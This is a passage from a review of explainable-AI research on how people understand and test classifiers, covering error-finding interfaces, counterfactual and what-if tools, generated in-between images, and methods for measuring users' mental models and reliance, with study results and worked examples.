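To find criticisms, the method takes each image's average similarity to all the data and subtracts its average similarity to the prototypes. An image is a good candidate if the result is far from zero in either direction. The result is 0.10 − 0 = 0.10 for a curled 7 and 0.45 − 0.50 = −0.05 for a plain or barred one. So the user would see a plain 7 and a barred 7 presented as typical, and a curled 7 as the case they don't cover. The method also favours criticisms that differ from each other.

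This calculation doesn't use the classifier's labels. The classifier may label every curled 7 correctly and make all its errors on plain ones. To learn about the classifier, someone could measure similarity with its own embedding, or look for prototypes separately among the examples it labels correctly and those it gets wrong. Criticisms might also discourage users from overgeneralising, though the experiments by Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder suggest that just showing exceptions may not be enough.

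### Tools for finding groups of errors

*AnchorViz* (Suh, Ghorashi and colleagues, 2019) lets people who are building a two-label text classifier decide what the directions on a map of documents mean. The user creates "anchors", each representing a concept through example documents or a list of words. Each anchor pulls similar documents towards it, so a document with an unexpected label stands out from its neighbours.

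In one of the paper's scenarios, a food blogger wants a classifier to pick out recipe pages. Restaurant menus shouldn't count, so the blogger makes an anchor from some menus to check that the classifier rejects pages like them. A few pages near the anchor have the label "recipe" and turn out to be from catering companies. The blogger hadn't thought of catering, but can now make an anchor for it and look for more such pages. In another scenario, a student looking for posts about guns makes an anchor with words such as "shoot" and finds that it attracts posts about photography.

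A common alternative, uncertainty sampling, shows people the cases with scores closest to the threshold between the labels. It can miss mistakes that the classifier makes with high confidence, including many cases of what Suh and colleagues call feature blindness, where the classifier has no feature for the concept that matters. For example, a recipe classifier with no feature for catering could mislabel every catering page with high confidence.

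In the first of two user studies, participants explored the errors of a fixed, partly built classifier. They found more errors with *AnchorViz* than random or uncertainty sampling would have, and the documents that the anchors brought out were more likely to involve feature blindness. In the second, participants built a classifier from scratch. Those who used *AnchorViz* reached about the same accuracy as those who used uncertainty sampling and keyword search, but labeled fewer documents. These are good results for people who can retrain a classifier, but someone who can only accept or reject its labels needs to predict its mistakes, which is a different skill from finding them.

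Sprite, a Microsoft system for models that analyse video, uses disagreements between two models to help users find errors. In Song, Ramos and Bodik's *Evaluating how interactive visualizations can assist in finding samples* (2023), one model classified the worker in each frame of construction site footage as small, medium, large or absent. A second model detected workers and drew boxes around them. A scatterplot shows one model's scores against the other's, so a frame where the classifier found no worker but the detector found one appears away from the rest. The user can tell that at least one model is wrong about that frame without knowing the true label. If both models make the same mistake, the frame doesn't stand out in the plot.

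A second view plots the scores on a timeline. A worker's size in the picture rarely changes much from one frame to the next, so a sudden dip in the scores or a burst of changing labels is suspicious.

Song and colleagues tested these views on 20 employees of a large technology company, about a third of whom had used machine learning for computer vision. All 20 could search the footage with a query language, and a researcher helped them write queries. Ten also had the two views. Participants had 20 minutes to find the classifier's errors and 20 minutes to find the detector's. The researchers sorted the participants' ideas about what caused the errors into 11 patterns, such as motion blur or poor light.

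| Average for each error pattern | Queries only | Queries and views |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier: images found by the group | 6.4 | 20.3 |
| Classifier: participants who found the pattern | 3.6 of 10 | 5.6 of 10 |
| Detector: images found by the group | 14.5 | 32.5 |
| Detector: participants who found the pattern | 4.3 of 10 | 6.4 of 10 |

People with the views also reported less mental effort. The image counts probably overstate the advantage, because consecutive video frames are nearly identical and the timeline makes it easy to collect many at once. The number of people who found each pattern is a better measure, and it rose by about two in ten. But the patterns are participants' own theories, which the researchers counted without checking. If someone blamed motion blur, for example, nobody tested whether the models did worse on blurred frames.

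*Set Visualizations for Comparing and Evaluating Machine Learning Models* (2025) applies a similar idea to several models at once. Its software groups inputs by which models gave them matching predictions, so that users can look for something the inputs in a group have in common. The paper presents this as a version of Cabrera's four stages in which the software does the grouping.

### When a convincing group misleads

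Software can also search for groups of errors automatically. A slice is a subset of the data that people can describe in a few words, such as photographs of stop signs in snow. Slice discovery algorithms use a model's embeddings and errors to look for slices where the model performs unusually badly. The user then looks at the images in each slice and describes what they have in common. Earlier evaluations often tested only whether people could find a description that fitted most of the images. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) checked whether the model actually performed worse on images that matched the description.

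The researchers trained the model, a ResNet-18, to recognise objects in everyday photographs. It could assign several labels to one photograph, but the study looked at one object at a time: aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis or broccoli. An error meant the model had missed the object. Fifteen computer science students each saw 12 groups of 20 photographs. Two algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot, produced some of the groups, and the rest were random samples of the model's errors. For each group, the student described the kind of photograph on which the model did badly.

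The researchers then collected new photographs that fitted each description. They calculated a performance gap:

gap = accuracy on photographs of the object in general − accuracy on photographs that fit the description

A description counted as correct if the model's detection rate was more than 20 percentage points lower in photographs that fitted the description than in all photographs of the same object. For example, if the model found skis in 70 percent of all ski photographs, it had to find them in fewer than 50 percent of those that fitted the description. Of the 180 descriptions, 136 had enough matching photographs for the test.

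| Source of the group | Correct descriptions | Average number of the 20 images that fitted |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Domino clearly helped, but PlaneSpot's advantage over random errors could have been due to chance, even though the students found its groups just as easy to describe as Domino's. About half of the descriptions written with PlaneSpot were wrong, and a company that acted on them might spend months collecting photographs its model didn't need.

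Descriptions that fitted their group well were about as likely to be correct as descriptions in general. When at least 15 of the 20 images fitted, 60 percent of the descriptions were correct, compared with 61 percent for the two algorithms overall. Johnson and colleagues suspect that this is because the algorithms look for errors. For example, a model might find the giraffe in 180 of 200 photographs of giraffes behind fences. An algorithm could group the 20 misses and show them to a student, who would see fences in every one and conclude that fences confuse the model. But the model finds 90 percent of the giraffes behind fences, which may be better than its average for giraffes. The student would need to see the other 180 photographs to learn this.

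The idea that failures are more informative than successes needs qualifying, because a failure can rule out a guess about the model but can't show how often the model gets such cases wrong.

The students also disagreed with each other. Three of them described each group, and for the two algorithms, all three gave equivalent descriptions only 25 percent of the time. For example, they all said that one group showed broccoli on pizza. For 30 percent of the groups, they gave three different descriptions. Johnson and colleagues see some value in this disagreement, because a team could discuss the rival hypotheses and test each one.

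Several students asked to see more photographs so that they could check their descriptions. Many existing tools would retrieve the images most similar to those that already support the hypothesis, which could make a wrong guess look even better. Johnson and colleagues suggest retrieving counterevidence instead, such as giraffes behind fences that the model did recognise. *Zeno* (2023) lets users define a slice of the data and measure how one or more models perform on all of it. The designers interviewed 18 machine learning practitioners before building the tool, and in four case studies practitioners used it to confirm known problems and find new ones. This works well if the data already includes the information that defines the slice, such as the time of day. Otherwise, someone has to look through the photographs for the relevant feature, such as a fence.

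### Accounting for the differences between cases

Even a good comparison case usually differs from the original in several ways, and the user has to work out how much each difference matters. Estate agents have the same problem when they value a house from the sale prices of similar houses. They adjust each price for differences in size, condition and location. *Comparables XAI* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) turned this practice into an interface for AI models that estimate a value, such as a price or a salary, rather than assign labels.

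One example in the paper concerns a house of 910 square feet. A comparable house sold for $600,000. It has 1,180 square feet, is in slightly worse condition and is 0.05 miles further from the centre of the city. The interface changes one attribute at a time and uses the AI model to work out what each change does to the price:

- reducing the area to 910 square feet: −$76,800
- improving the condition from 3 to 4: +$2,800
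- moving the house 0.05 miles closer to the centre: +$44,800

The adjusted price is about $570,700. The same method adjusts a second comparable from $710,000 to $662,300. The interface then averages the two adjusted prices, weighting them 46 and 54 percent by how similar each house was before the adjustments, and gets $620,200.

The steps are useful partly because a user can object to them. In this example, moving a house by about 80 metres adds almost $45,000 to the estimate, which is hard to believe. A user who saw only the final estimate would have missed this.

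Zhang and colleagues call such a series of steps a trace. The model's prices may rise quickly with size for small houses and slowly for large ones. A trace follows this curve in short straight sections, whereas a simpler method would use a fixed price per square foot. A trace is easier to read when it changes few attributes at each step, changes each attribute only once, and uses steps of similar size that don't reverse direction. The software balances these qualities against accuracy.

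In the main experiment, 330 people recruited online estimated house prices or salaries and gave a range they were 90 percent sure contained the true value. Some saw only the comparables, and others also saw a simple regression formula, fixed-rate adjustments or traces. People who saw traces made smaller errors than the other groups and gave narrower ranges. Across all groups, errors were smaller with two or three comparables than with one, but grew again with a fourth.

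However, the participants may not have learned much about the model. The interface displayed its own estimate, and estimates from traces had already been more accurate than the others in the researchers' simulations, so someone who just copied the number would also have done better. The participants were also estimating a house's true value, which can be very different from what the model predicts. For the 910-square-foot house, the model predicted only $504,600. It had also underestimated both comparables, and the interface avoided some of that error by starting from their real sale prices.

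Some of the 25 students in an earlier study found the full traces overwhelming. One stopped opening them after a few practice cases convinced him that the adjusted prices were sound. The five property professionals whom Zhang and colleagues interviewed liked changing one attribute at a time because it resembled their own work. But one pointed out that the houses in the middle of a trace don't exist and have no market price, so adjustments based on them could add uncertainty.

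## How do interfaces let users change an input and test a guess?

Some interfaces let users change an input and run the classifier again. Users can then create a case that would settle a question but may be missing from a collection of past cases, such as a picture of the Kenwood bag in the shade.

In a careful test, the user states a guess about the classifier, predicts what label the input will get after one change, makes that change, looks at the result, and revises the guess if the prediction was wrong. The user has to make the prediction before seeing the result because people can make almost any result fit a vague guess.

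What-if software mostly supports the middle of this cycle. *PRAXA* (2025), a framework based on a review of such tools, describes their use as a series of user actions, each paired with a system response. Users usually state a guess and predict the result only in their heads, if at all.

### A guess about loans

Suppose a classifier rejects an applicant who earns $38,000 a year and owes $12,000. When a loan officer raises the income to $45,000, the classifier approves the applicant, so the officer guesses that it approves anyone who earns more than $40,000. In fact, it approves anyone whose debt is no more than 30 percent of their income.

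| Application | Income | Debt | Debt as a share of income | Officer's prediction | Classifier's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | $38,000 | $12,000 | 32% | – | Reject |
| First change | $45,000 | $12,000 | 27% | – | Approve |
| Test 1 | $60,000 | $12,000 | 20% | Approve | Approve |
| Test 2 | $38,000 | $10,000 | 26% | Reject | Approve |

Test 1 could hardly have disproved the officer's guess, because almost any sensible lending rule that approves someone on $45,000 will also approve them on $60,000. Test 2 returns to the original income, which is too low for approval under the officer's guess, and changes only the debt. The classifier approves, so the guess is wrong.

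The officer now knows that debt matters, but the four results still fit more than one rule. The classifier might use debt as a share of income, or it might approve anyone whose income exceeds their debt by at least $27,000. Testing an applicant who earns $100,000 and owes $40,000 would distinguish between these rules, because the first implies a rejection and the second an approval.

Changing one thing at a time shows what caused a new label, but only for that applicant. If the officer had started with someone earning $60,000 and cut their debt from $12,000 to $10,000, the label would have stayed the same, and debt might have seemed irrelevant. An interface that also shows the score makes this mistake less likely, because the score can change without crossing the threshold.

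### Editing by hand

*The What-If Tool* (Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2019) describes a free program from Google Research for testing guesses about a model. It needs a dataset and a way to run the model, but no access to the model's internals. The user selects a case, types in a new value and runs the model again. The tool then shows the new score and how much it changed.

In one example, a neural network uses US census data to classify people by whether they earn at least $50,000 a year. It gives a person with capital gains of $3,411 a score of 0.336, which means less than $50,000. Raising the gains to $20,000 lifts the score to 0.991. A user might reasonably conclude that larger gains always raise the score.

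The tool can also find the most similar real person with the opposite label. In this case, that person had no capital gains, which doesn't fit the user's conclusion. They were also slightly younger and worked longer hours, so the comparison alone doesn't show that the gains made the difference. A third feature, the partial dependence plot, varies one value for the selected person and keeps the rest fixed. It showed that the network treats a small gain as a sign of low income, but not a gain of zero, which was the value for about 90 percent of the people in the data.

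The plot could easily have missed this pattern. By default, it calculates the score at ten evenly spaced values between the lowest and highest in the data. If gains run from zero to $100,000, those values are about $11,000 apart, and the plot skips everything between zero and $11,000. The user can set a narrower range, but must first suspect that there is something to find there.

A search for similar cases can also suggest a guess that the user would not have thought of. MIT students trained a simple classifier on Boston police records to predict whether officers would frisk a person they had stopped. As the students expected, age, gender and race mattered. But for many of the people stopped, the most similar case with the opposite label differed only in the date, the time and the officer's identity number. The students had not planned to study the officers, but the officer's identity turned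 out to have the strongest influence on the classifier's output.

In another case, a researcher at a large technology company noticed that the plot for one feature was flat for every data point they opened. A bug had been keeping that feature from reaching the model. The tool's developers chose which cases to report and had no comparison group, so these cases show what such a tool can reveal but not how often it does.

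Wexler and colleagues first hoped the tool would reach journalists and activists, but found that it suited people who already had some machine learning experience. *A Visual Tool for Interactive Model Explanation using Sensitivity Analysis* (2025) likewise describes it as flexible but hard to set up without programming skills. Interactivity could also confuse users. One display rearranged itself whenever they moved the classification threshold, which they found so confusing that the developers replaced it with a steadier one.

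### Letting software find the change

Instead of trying changes one by one, a user can ask the software for the smallest change that produces a different label. The What-If Tool answers with a real case from the data. Other methods construct a new input, a computed counterfactual. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, set out the standard way of doing this. The software looks for the changed input with the lowest value of:

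λ × (score of the changed input − target score)² + distance from the original input

The first term penalises missing the target, and the second penalises large changes. The software gradually raises the weight λ until the score is close enough to the target. It also starts from several random points, because a search can get stuck at a solution that is only better than those near it. The different solutions can serve as alternative counterfactuals.

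The answer depends on how the software measures distance. The rejected applicant in the loan example has an income of $38,000 and a debt of $12,000, and could reach the 30 percent limit in many ways. The table compares three of them. The scaled measures divide each change by how much that feature typically varies between applicants, here $20,000 for income and $4,000 for debt.

| Change | Total in dollars | Scaled, added up | Scaled, straight line |
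|---|---|---|---|
| Debt falls by $600 | **600** | 0.150 | 0.150 |
| Income rises by $2,000 | 2,000 | **0.100** | 0.100 |
| Income rises by $1,385 and debt falls by $185 | 1,570 | 0.115 | **0.083** |

A different row is closest under each measure. In plain dollars, the small cut in debt is closest. After scaling, the rise in income is closest, because $2,000 is little compared with the usual differences in income. Straight-line distance squares the changes before adding them, so several small changes can count as closer than one larger one. A user who saw only one of these answers might conclude that the classifier relies mainly on debt, or mainly on income, although all three rows come from the same classifier.

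Wachter and colleagues found similar differences in a neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. They looked for the smallest change to each student's inputs that would bring the prediction to the average. For a white student with a grade average of 3.1 and an exam score of 39, measuring the change by unscaled straight-line distance gave a grade average of 1.5 and an exam score of 38.4. Scaling the features first gave 3.0 and 34. Adding up the scaled changes instead lowered only the exam score, to 34. They recommend starting with this last kind of measure because counterfactuals that change few things are easier to understand.

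The unscaled version also gave another student a grade average of −1.6, which is impossible. At first, the software assigned fractional values to race, which could only be 0 or 1 in the data. When the researchers allowed only those two values, every counterfactual for a Black student changed the student's race to white, which shows that the network was using race. Counterfactuals for white students from the same network never changed race, so a classifier may use a feature even when a counterfactual doesn't change it.

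A counterfactual can be a good test of a classifier and still be poor advice. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (Beretta, 2026) gives the example of a student who fails a multiple-choice exam and would have passed with different answers to questions 3 and 6. That is true of the marking, but it won't help the student with next week's exam. The distance between the original input and the counterfactual is also a crude measure of effort. A $700 rise in monthly pay is the same distance for someone who earns $8,000 as for someone who earns $1,200, but it is much harder for the second person to get.

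Beretta's interface, Feature Space Navigator, lets users choose which features to change. Each feature has a slider, coloured to show the score the model would give at each value if nothing else changed. In a demonstration with German credit data, an applicant asks for a smaller loan, which improves the score but doesn't change the label. Shortening the repayment period then changes the label to "good". The colours make promising changes easy to find, but they also show the result before the user has predicted it. The interface also allows combinations of values that make no sense, and nobody has yet tested it with users.

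### Edits that mean something to a doctor

Single numbers in a table are easy to edit, but a heartbeat trace has more than a hundred measurements, and doctors don't think about them one by one. In *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs*, Suresh, Lewis and colleagues (2022) worked with a cardiologist to choose four edits that are more useful than changing single measurements. The user can make all or part of the trace taller, flatter, wider or narrower.

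The classifier was a neural network that sorted single heartbeats into normal beats and three kinds of abnormal beat. It was right 98.3 percent of the time overall, but about 89 percent of the heartbeats were normal. For two of the abnormal kinds, it was right only about 70 percent of the time.

The interface finds the 50 training examples whose embeddings are closest to the selected heartbeat's embedding. It displays them as a row of dots, coloured by label and ordered by similarity, beside a chart of how many have each label. The user can select dots to overlay their traces. After the user edits the heartbeat, a second row shows the neighbours of the edited version, and lines connect the examples that appear in both rows.

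Eleven physicians and three final-year medical students tried three versions of the interface while thinking aloud. One showed the label, its probability and a heat map of the trace. Another showed the neighbours, and the third added the editor. Each version was tested on 12 heartbeats, four of which the classifier got wrong.

| How often participants agreed with the label | Heat map | Neighbours | Neighbours and editor |
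|---|---|---|---|
| When it was right | 64% | 70% | 67% |
| When it was wrong | 73% | 48% | 50% |

With the heat map, participants agreed with wrong labels at least as often as with right ones. Half of them convinced themselves of a wrong label after leaning towards the correct one. The neighbours seem to have made this less common, perhaps because participants could see that the examples didn't resemble the heartbeat or each other. But each average for wrong labels comes from only 14 people and four heartbeats, and the cases not counted as agreement include people who were unsure as well as people who disagreed.

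The editor made almost no difference to these figures, but the study wasn't a good test of it. Participants always used the editor last, on different heartbeats, after practising with the neighbours.

Participants' comments are more informative. Ten participants used the editor to test a guess. One physician thought the classifier had labelled a beat as ventricular ectopic (an extra beat that starts in the lower chambers of the heart) because the beat was narrow, and predicted that widening it would make the neighbours more normal. It did, and the physician became more confident in the label.

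That confidence may have been misplaced. The medical premise was doubtful because, as another participant pointed out, ventricular ectopic beats are typically broad. The edit may also have been a weak test. Several other participants made edits that they expected to produce more abnormal neighbours but got more normal ones, which Suresh and colleagues attribute to the shortage of abnormal beats in the training data. If many edits push a beat towards normal, widening it could have done the same even if the classifier was not especially sensitive to width. Making the same beat narrower or taller would have helped to check this.

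The medical students often didn't use the editor because they couldn't think of anything to test. Five participants, most of them physicians, made edits but couldn't explain the result.

### Moving between known images

Pictures are even harder to edit. Few people could draw a series of images in which a coat gradually becomes a bag. In *From Embeddings to Exploration*, Vanbrabant, Thys and colleagues (2026) present LAPEX, a system they built to generate the images in between.

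LAPEX uses a second neural network, a variational autoencoder, trained on the same images as the classifier. One half of it, the encoder, turns an image into a short embedding. The other half, the decoder, turns an embedding back into an image. Maps made with t-SNE have no decoder, so the user can open the dots but not the spaces between them. In LAPEX, any point on the map can become an image in three steps:

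1. The software converts the point's position on the map into an embedding.
2. The decoder turns the embedding into an image.
3. The classifier under study labels the image.

LAPEX does this for a dense grid of points and colours the whole map by label, with stronger colours for higher confidence. The user can also choose two points and move a slider between them. If their embeddings are (2, −1) and (0, 3), the point a quarter of the way from the first to the second is (1.5, 0). The image changes as the slider moves, and the user can see where the label flips.

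Sixteen researchers with a background in computer science compared LAPEX with a static t-SNE map. The classifiers labelled small greyscale images of handwritten digits or clothing, and were far simpler than current systems. Each person used both interfaces, one with digits and the other with clothing, in varying order.

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| 1. Explain when the classifier chooses one label over another, such as 1 or 7, and draw the boundary | No significant difference in scores |
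| 2. Find the smallest changes that would make it label a 7 as a 9, or a coat as a bag | Average score of 63% with the static map and 90% with LAPEX |
| 3. Rank three pairs of labels by how similar they are | No significant difference in scores |
| 4. Decide which of three regions of the map to trust | Not scored, but nine people trusted an empty region more with LAPEX |

In Task 1, the eight people who used the static map second were more confident in their answers with it than with LAPEX. The static map's clusters look tidier, and Vanbrabant and colleagues warn that this can make people overconfident. In Task 3, people did better with clothing than with digits with either interface, probably because the types of clothing look more distinct.

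The main result in favour of LAPEX comes from Task 2, and ten of the 16 participants named the gradual change between images as LAPEX's most useful feature. But participants had the slider while they answered, so the result shows that they could read the answer from it. Nobody tested whether they could then predict labels for new images without it. The slider also changes many features of the image at once. As a 7 becomes a 9, its top may close while its stem bends, so the user can see when the label flips but not which change caused it.

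With 16 people, the study had an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect only if the effect was at least 0.75 standard deviations. The effect in Task 2 was 0.63 standard deviations. It was statistically significant, but the true improvement could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 52 percentage points. The study could also easily have missed a moderate difference in Tasks 1 and 3, so those results don't show that the interfaces were equally good.

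Besides the slider, the two maps differed in how they arranged images. The static map used the classifier's own outputs, while LAPEX used the autoencoder's embeddings. Either the slider or the arrangement could have affected the scores.

### When the input could not exist

The three regions in Task 4 were one where all the images had the same label, one where several labels overlapped, and one beyond all the data. The third region was blank on the static map, but LAPEX filled it with generated images and confident labels. Compared with their rankings on the static map, five people moved this region above the one with overlapping labels, and four moved it above the one with a single label. Some of these changes may have come from switching between digits and clothing. Even so, people seem to have trusted a clear label on a generated image more than an uncertain label on a real one, although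 the grid's help text had told them that its images were generated.

A confident label is weak evidence here because the decoder turns any embedding into an image, and the classifier has to give that image one of its ten labels, even if the image shows nothing recognisable. The classifier's score doesn't measure how familiar the image is.

A classifier with one input, *x*, shows why. Suppose it calculates its score as 1 / (1 + *e*^(−2*x*)) and all its training examples had values of *x* between −2 and 2. At 2, the edge of the training data, the score is 0.98. At 10, far outside the data, it is above 0.99999999. The score rises because the input is further from the boundary between the labels, even though it is also further from the training examples. More complicated classifiers, such as neural networks, can be overconfident in the same way.

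An image can also be unlike real data and still look normal. Wachter and colleagues point out that a change too small for people to notice can give an image an entirely different label. The changed image is mathematically an excellent counterfactual because it is so close to the original, but a camera probably wouldn't produce it, and users learn little from it about ordinary photographs. Wachter and colleagues conclude that a counterfactual must be close to the original and also come from a "possible world".

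Staying between real images helps, but a shape halfway between two digits may still not be a digit. The decoder can also lose details that the classifier relies on. LAPEX partly checks for this by showing the classifier's label for each real image beside its label for the autoencoder's copy. If the labels differ, the copy has lost or changed something that affects the classification. Vanbrabant and colleagues also recommend marking generated images clearly and showing how far each one is from the nearest real example. They treat generated images as a source of hypotheses that users should check against real images.

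### Writing the guess down

The interfaces described so far let users run a test without stating what they are testing. *Enhancing XAI Interpretation through a Reverse Mapping from Insights to Visualizations* (Nuthalapati, Hinds and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that starts with what users think a set of charts means. The charts show how much each feature contributed to a model's predictions, and users type in their interpretation. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, turns it into a structured claim and flags anything missing. The software then highlights the relevant part of the chart or draws another that suits the claim better.

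In one example, the model predicts how much a patient's diabetes will progress, which is a number rather than a label. A user looks at a scatter plot and writes that blood pressure contributes to increased progression in most patients. The system rewrites this as a testable claim that blood pressure raises more patients' predictions than it lowers. A new chart makes the two counts easier to compare, and the claim turns out to be false.

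Twenty-five people recruited online tried the prototype, and 84 percent called the added visuals "very helpful". When they missed an error in a statement with only the original chart, they noticed it 56 percent of the time after seeing the added visuals. The study had no comparison group, and people might have caught some of these errors if they had simply been asked to look again. In separate interviews, one of three participants said typing out an interpretation had made him think critically about the data. The interviewees also found some of the new charts had no clear connection to what they had written.

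Reverse Mapping checks whether the user has read a chart correctly. It doesn't change an input and rerun the model, so it can't reveal where the chart misrepresents the model. The language model could also misinterpret the user's sentence and test a different claim from the one the user meant, so it matters that users can see and correct the structured version.

*Editable XAI* (2026) goes further by having users write the rules themselves. In an early study, 14 people recruited from a university built and edited a rule that they understood and agreed with, while trying to make it more accurate. The researchers then trained a model using the rule and asked the participants to predict its outputs. People probably find it easier to predict a model based on their own rule than one somebody else trained.

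## How can a mental model and appropriate reliance be measured?

Researchers can't observe a mental model directly, so they infer it from what people can do or say. In the *Editable XAI* study, for example, participants had to predict a model's outputs. Reliance is easier to observe because it is behaviour, but it needs a separate test, because a guard might correctly predict that a gun detector will flag a bag of crisps, yet be unable to tell whether the object in a blurred picture is a bag. The Kenwood reviewers, by contrast, could overrule the detector without being able to predict it.

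Researchers use five main kinds of test for mental models.

| Test | What the person does | What a good score can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | Predicts the label for a new input | They may be right for the wrong reason |
| Counterfactual simulation | Changes an input so that it gets a different label | A large or lucky change can work without any understanding |
| Error prediction | Says whether the classifier will be right or wrong | Always answering "right" scores well if errors are rare |
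| Drawing or describing | Explains how the classifier works | A fluent account may not help with new cases |
| Self-rating | Rates their own understanding | They may be mistaken |

### Scoring 70 percent without knowing anything

Suppose a classifier labels 100 test images, 70 of them correctly, and participants have to say which labels are wrong. The table compares three invented participants.

| Participant | Errors spotted, out of 30 | Correct labels flagged as errors, out of 70 | Total score |
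|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "right" | 0 | 0 | 70% |
| Flags 30 images at random | 9 | 21 | 58% |
| Has noticed that dark images cause trouble | 18 | 18 | 70% |

On total score, the third participant looks no better than the first, who has learned nothing. The score even penalises the second, who knows how often the classifier fails but not where.

A better measure of skill is the share of errors spotted minus the share of correct labels wrongly flagged. This gives 0 for the first participant, 30 − 30 = 0 for the second, and 60 − 26 = 34 percentage points for the third. Anyone who guesses or always gives the same answer scores about zero.

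Forward simulation has the same problem. A participant who labels every image correctly and assumes that the classifier does too will predict its label correctly 70 percent of the time. This participant will be wrong on all 30 of the classifier's errors, so researchers need to report those cases separately. Some use a test in which half of the classifier's labels are wrong, so that assuming it is always right scores only 50 percent, but participants then see a much worse classifier than the one they would use at work.

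### Shortcuts in simulation tests

Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, studied how people arrive at their answers. They trained small neural networks to classify wines by quality and mushrooms by edibility, using six attributes for each. Twenty-four undergraduates thought aloud as they predicted the labels and then tried to change the labels. They could use two kinds of explanation: weights to multiply by the attributes and add up, and rules in the form of a decision tree.

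Few students did the full calculation. Some roughly summed the attributes with the largest weights. Others skipped the arithmetic and judged by whether a value looked high or low on the screen. When they had to change a label, some always altered the attribute at the top of the tree, and some repeated a change they had made to an earlier case.

In the main study, 340 people recruited online did 40 trials of each task. The researchers balanced the labels, so guessing would score 50 percent in forward simulation. People predicted 78.7 percent of the mushroom labels correctly with the decision tree on the screen and 63.9 percent without it. For wine, they scored 74.8 percent with the tree and 63.9 percent without it. A test that leaves the explanation on the screen therefore partly measures how well people can read it, as with the slider in the LAPEX study. People who had learned from weights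 did about equally well whether or not the weights were on the screen.

Counterfactual simulation was harder. For wine, people changed the label in 43.6 percent of trials after learning from weights and 26.8 percent after learning from rules. These figures aren't directly comparable with the forward scores, because there is no 50 percent baseline for guessing. Interpreting them requires knowing how often a random change flips the label. The scoring also accepted any change that flipped the label, however large, so someone could succeed by pushing a slider much further than necessary.

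To explain these results, the researchers built CoXAM, a computer model of a user who has limited memory and chooses between shortcuts by weighing accuracy against time. By fitting it to the participants' answers, they estimated that people with rules had reused an earlier change in about 43 percent of counterfactual trials. Reusing an earlier change was also the least accurate strategy. The researchers inferred the 43 percent from which attributes people changed and by how much, since nobody asked these participants how they had decided. The figure may be higher among users in general, because the researchers excluded another 300 people who failed a simple comprehension check.

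### Giving credit for near misses

A prediction can be wrong by a little or by a lot. When a classifier has 50 labels, almost everyone may get the difficult cases wrong, and a simple count of correct answers can't show who came closest. Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2024), in *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems*, proposed using the system's own scores to give partial credit. One of their measures is Loss in Value:

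loss = the system's value for its own choice − its value for the choice the person predicted

The measure was designed for game-playing AI, but the same subtraction works with a classifier's scores. Image A in the earlier table of digits scored 0.55 for 9, 0.40 for 4 and 0.05 for 7. Someone who predicted 4 would lose 0.15 (0.55 − 0.40), and someone who predicted 7 would lose 0.50. A simple count of correct predictions would give both people zero.

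*Loss in Value* (Hamid, Dodge and colleagues, 2025) tried the measure of the same name on 69 people with no background in AI. Using either the original explanations or a redesigned set, the participants predicted 17 moves by an AI that played a larger version of noughts and crosses. Counting right and wrong answers showed a visible difference between the groups on only one move, while the Loss in Value measure showed differences on six.

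On three of those six moves, the redesign did harm. It listed the AI's five best options from its previous move, and people kept choosing from this list after the game had changed and made it outdated. This is useful for designers to know, but the researchers picked the six moves by looking at the plots, and a finer measure also makes visible differences more likely to appear by chance.

The loss is based on the AI's own estimates, so it can be very different from how much a wrong prediction matters to the people affected. If a detector scores an image 0.51 for "gun" and 0.49 for "no gun", the loss for a wrong prediction is only 0.02, even though that prediction could decide whether the police come to the school.

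### Asking people to describe the system

Counting correct predictions doesn't show which part of a mental model is wrong, as Schrills and Franke (2020) point out in *How to Answer Why*. Their example is an AI that considers the time of day when diagnosing diabetes, because meals affect blood sugar. Some users might not know that the time matters, while others might assume a connection the AI never learned. Both groups would make wrong predictions, but they would need different corrections.

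Schrills and Franke propose asking users to reconstruct the AI's rules by choosing conditions from a list, such as "if blood glucose is above this level and the patient is tired, diabetes becomes more likely". Researchers could then count the parts that are correct, missing or wrongly connected. Schrills and Franke give no data for this method. It works best with a mock-up whose rules the researchers wrote themselves, because a neural network has no list of rules to check the answers against.

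Other methods let people use their own words or drawings, but Block and Ragan (2020) describe problems with each in *Micro-entries*. People interviewed afterwards forget details and overgeneralise. People who think aloud tend to fall silent when the task gets hard, which may be when their thoughts are most interesting. Drawing a good diagram of a system takes practice.

Block and Ragan suggest asking users to write short notes throughout a session about the patterns they notice and why they believe in them. The notes would show when a belief changed and what the user had just seen. But writing them could also improve the mental model they are supposed to measure, much as prompts to explain seem to have helped Chi's pupils. To avoid giving only one group in an experiment this extra help, researchers should ask both groups for notes or save their questions until the end.

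### Feeling able to predict a classifier

A much easier method is to ask people how well they understand a system. In *Perceived System Predictability*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) developed a questionnaire for this, in which people rate six statements, such as "There is a consistent pattern in the system's behavior", from 1 to 7. They first tested it on 200 people who saw a fictional classifier sort coloured shapes into classes A and B. The ratings differed as expected between versions that were easier and harder to predict, although not for every pair of versions.

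Another 200 people saw a real classifier label 20 sentences from invented restaurant reviews as positive or negative. The classifier added up a score for each word and handled negation badly, so it labeled "Wasn't good..." as positive. Half the labels were wrong. Participants then predicted the labels of new sentences and filled in the questionnaire.

People's ratings of how predictable the classifier was barely correlated with how many labels they predicted correctly (0.05). When the researchers added random noise to the word scores, people's predictions got worse but their ratings did not fall. Showing the importance of each word as a heat map instead of a bar chart raised the ratings without improving the predictions.

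Schuff and colleagues suspect an illusion of explanatory depth. People could judge whether a review was positive, and may have mistaken this for knowing what the classifier would say. They had no such opinion about the coloured shapes. The ratings were still somewhat informative. In an analysis that also allowed for trust and several other factors, people who found the classifier more predictable predicted it somewhat better, and those who trusted it more predicted it worse.

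Some participants could also type in their own sentences and see the label. About a fifth of them never did, and using this feature had no detectable effect on the number of correct predictions.

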